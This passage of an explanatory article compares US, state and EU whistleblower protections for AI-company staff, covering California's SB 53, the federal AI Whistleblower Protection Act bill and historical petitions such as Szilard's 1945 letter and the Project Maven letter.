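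| General whistleblower law, New York | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Lawsuit for the job and back pay |
| SB 315, Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | The same group as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | The same, plus a state agency | Lawsuit under the state's general Whistleblower Act |
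| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (a bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department, the employee's own boss | Job back and double back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former workers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | National courts; the employer must justify the penalty |

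### Signing together as a labour right

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the only law in the table that Congress wrote to protect people who act together. Employees may act together for their "mutual aid or protection" whether or not they have a union, and a petition is a common way to do so. But the petition has to concern their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that workers may appeal to the public and to legislators, but warned that an appeal's connection to their own jobs can be too weak for the law to protect it.

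A letter about what a customer does with the company's software is near the limit of what the law protects. The labour board might have clarified this in the case of the Google workers dismissed in 2019, but Google settled.

Going public carries a further risk. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI staff who publicly warn that their employer's product is dangerous are therefore better protected if they connect the warning to their terms of work.

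In 1947 Congress excluded supervisors from the National Labor Relations Act, meaning anyone who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees. The courts also exclude managers who help to set company policy. The insiders whose views carry the most weight are often in one of these groups. The Act probably didn't protect the 20 or more directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Google's chief executive, or the chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though it may have protected junior engineers who knew much less.

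### Secrets of state and statements to investors

People with access to classified information may not publish it, even for a good reason, because the Espionage Act has no public-interest exception. Congress has instead created narrow official routes. The contractor laws in the table let employees of most federal contractors report a serious danger to Congress or an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Intelligence work has separate rules. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

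Since 2014 the law has also barred agencies from revoking a security clearance because its holder made a lawful report. This protection is hard to use because courts are very reluctant to review an agency's judgement about who deserves a clearance.

The SEC's rule helps AI staff indirectly. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company, whether public or a private one that sells shares, may be misleading investors if it assures them that its models are safe while knowing otherwise. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC, so it doesn't protect statements to a newspaper. In 2018 the Supreme Court also ruled that, under the law behind the rule, only people who had first reported to the SEC could sue for double back pay. AIWI points out that US staff who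 report to European officials have to follow a separate procedure to qualify for the SEC's protection.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 of 2025 was the first of three state laws on the most capable AI models. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though more probably do now.

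The law has two levels of protection. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. This group could include everyone who works on information security or only the safety team, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

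A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This heading therefore doesn't protect an employee who expects 40 deaths, or one who fears that a person will direct a model to carry out a huge cyberattack.

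The other level is simpler and probably more useful. Employees in any job may report a breach of SB 53 itself to the authorities. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, must not make materially misleading statements about those risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 thus made some of what worried the 2024 signers illegal, and whistleblower law already protected employees who reported illegal acts.

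Under either heading, the report must go to an official or a responsible person inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as covering employees who "warn the public", but the text published by FindLaw does not list the public or the press as recipients.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the penalty, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating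 against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but SB 53 would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI only if she had reported something the law covers, and ordinary harm to children does not count as a catastrophic risk.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue at which SB 53 classes a developer as large. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone in the covered group may use it in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report. An employee who used the channel to report an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under this section if the company identified and dismissed them.

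New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff there are still no worse off than Californians, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of serious danger, even to a single person.

Illinois has a similar overlap. SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, repeats most of California's whistleblower section almost word for word but omits its rules on the burden of proof, court orders and legal fees. The state's general Whistleblower Act already lets any employee tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" and sets no threshold of 50 victims. For most reports to officials, Illinois staff would do better to use the older law.

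### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, argues that non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from reporting concerns to the federal government, and reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it. The bill's remedies include double back pay, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 1792*.

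The bill would reach more people than SB 53 because it covers former employees and independent contractors. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill may not protect evaluators contracted to test a company's models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap would matter because states have written most of the American rules that an AI company could break.

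In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, so the coming Democratic majority will not necessarily hurt the bill.

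Another proposal could reduce protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that the package's author hoped for a vote in December. If Congress passed it without whistleblower protections, staff in California might lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because it applies to every industry.

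### Europe's conditions for going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is the only law in the table that expressly protects some whistleblowers who go to the public. They normally qualify if they have reported to the authorities without an adequate response, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that an official report would bring retaliation. An agreement with the employer cannot waive these rights. Someone who signs an open letter without having reported anything would usually not qualify.

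According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive explicitly covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be committing a breach that staff can report.

The AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing these duties, has run its own reporting channel since November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel too, but AIWI notes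 that the Directive's protection from retaliation depends on a contract under EU law. Google DeepMind's London staff also lack that protection.

### A Met Lab scientist in 1945

Szilard's co-signers broke no law by sending a petition through Army channels, but hardly any law would have protected them if the Army had wanted them dismissed. The constitutional right to petition restrains the government, and most of the scientists worked for the University of Chicago. A 1912 law protected civil servants who petitioned Congress, so it covered neither these scientists nor a petition to the president. The National Labor Relations Act protected joint action over working conditions, which the petition did not mention. Scientists who talked to a newspaper could have been prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

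A physicist who works for the contractor running a nuclear weapons laboratory may now report a serious danger there to Congress or an inspector general, and she has a remedy if her employer punishes her for it. But Szilard's petition concerned a decision that the president was entitled to make. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, does not protect disclosures that merely object to a lawful policy decision, and the contractor law does not list the president among the officials who can receive protected disclosures. A physicist who repeated the 1945 petition would probably have little more protection than its signers had.

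### A Google engineer in 2018

An ordinary engineer who signed the Project Maven letter had a reasonable but contested claim under labour law. The letter was a joint appeal to the employer, and it argued that the contract would make it harder for Google to hire good people. But it was mainly about the use of the software in war, and Google could have replied that choosing customers is up to management. The engineer could also have cited California's ban on employers controlling their employees' political activities. The state's general whistleblower law would not have helped, because the signers did not accuse Google of breaking any law.

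An engineer who signed the April 2026 letter against classified work was in nearly the same position. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law does not cover most objections to a Pentagon contract. The AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military use. The contractor laws could protect an engineer who reported a specific danger arising from the contract, but few engineers will see what happens on a classified network.

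### An unnamed OpenAI employee in 2024

The employee who signed anonymously in June 2024 had the best labour claim of the three, because much of the letter was about terms of employment such as gagging agreements, vested pay and retaliation. In 2023 the labour board had ruled, in a case about a Michigan hospital, that an employer may not even offer ordinary staff a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Supervisors could not use that ruling, and a later board can reverse it. Other laws offered less protection. California's covered reports of illegal conduct, but the signers mostly feared risks that were still legal. Sayidali and colleagues say that the law offered Kokotajlo only "scant protection" when he risked his equity that spring.

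A person in the same job now has a safer way to report. If she works on safety, she can tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, and OpenAI may not use a contract to stop her. She can also use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires and expect a monthly update. If she signed the same open letter, she would still have only the labour claim. Someone who had left OpenAI, as two of the unnamed signers had, would gain more from the federal bill, because SB 53 covers only employees.

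SB 53 may not protect the three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 in their dispute. It probably covered them as employees if California law governs their contracts. But the dispute is partly about their dealings with outside safety organisations, which SB 53 does not list as recipients of protected disclosures.

### Should the law protect more people?

The argument for wider protection is that staff see a danger before regulators do. A law that protects them only after an illegal act will always come too late for a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate. SB 53's threshold has a similar problem, because an employee who must first work out whether a new kind of failure could injure 51 people may keep quiet.

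The obvious objection to protecting signers is that they might reveal trade secrets. Since 2016, American law has exempted from liability anyone who gives a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law. Extending this exemption to reports of serious but lawful dangers would be a modest change. Public disclosure is a harder case, because rivals and hostile governments can read it too, and an account of how to steal a model could help someone steal it.

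Wider protection would also bring more mistaken warnings. In the earlier example of 1,000 secret programs, a law that removed all the risk of signing would uncover 30 more dangers (60 instead of 30) and cause 162 more false alarms (180 instead of 18). The law is worth having if finding a danger does more than 5.4 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That seems very likely when the danger is a catastrophe and a false alarm leads to a confidential inquiry. It is less clear when the false alarm is public and a company loses customers over it.

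Companies might also respond as Groves did on the Manhattan Project, by letting each employee know less.

These arguments favour broad protection for confidential reports to officials and narrower protection for public ones, which is roughly the European approach. Its weakness is that it depends on officials being able to act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If an official cannot act on a warning, the employee has a good reason to go to the public. The problem is worse when the government is responsible for the danger. In July 1945 only Congress could have questioned the president on the scientists' behalf, and very few of its members knew the bomb existed.
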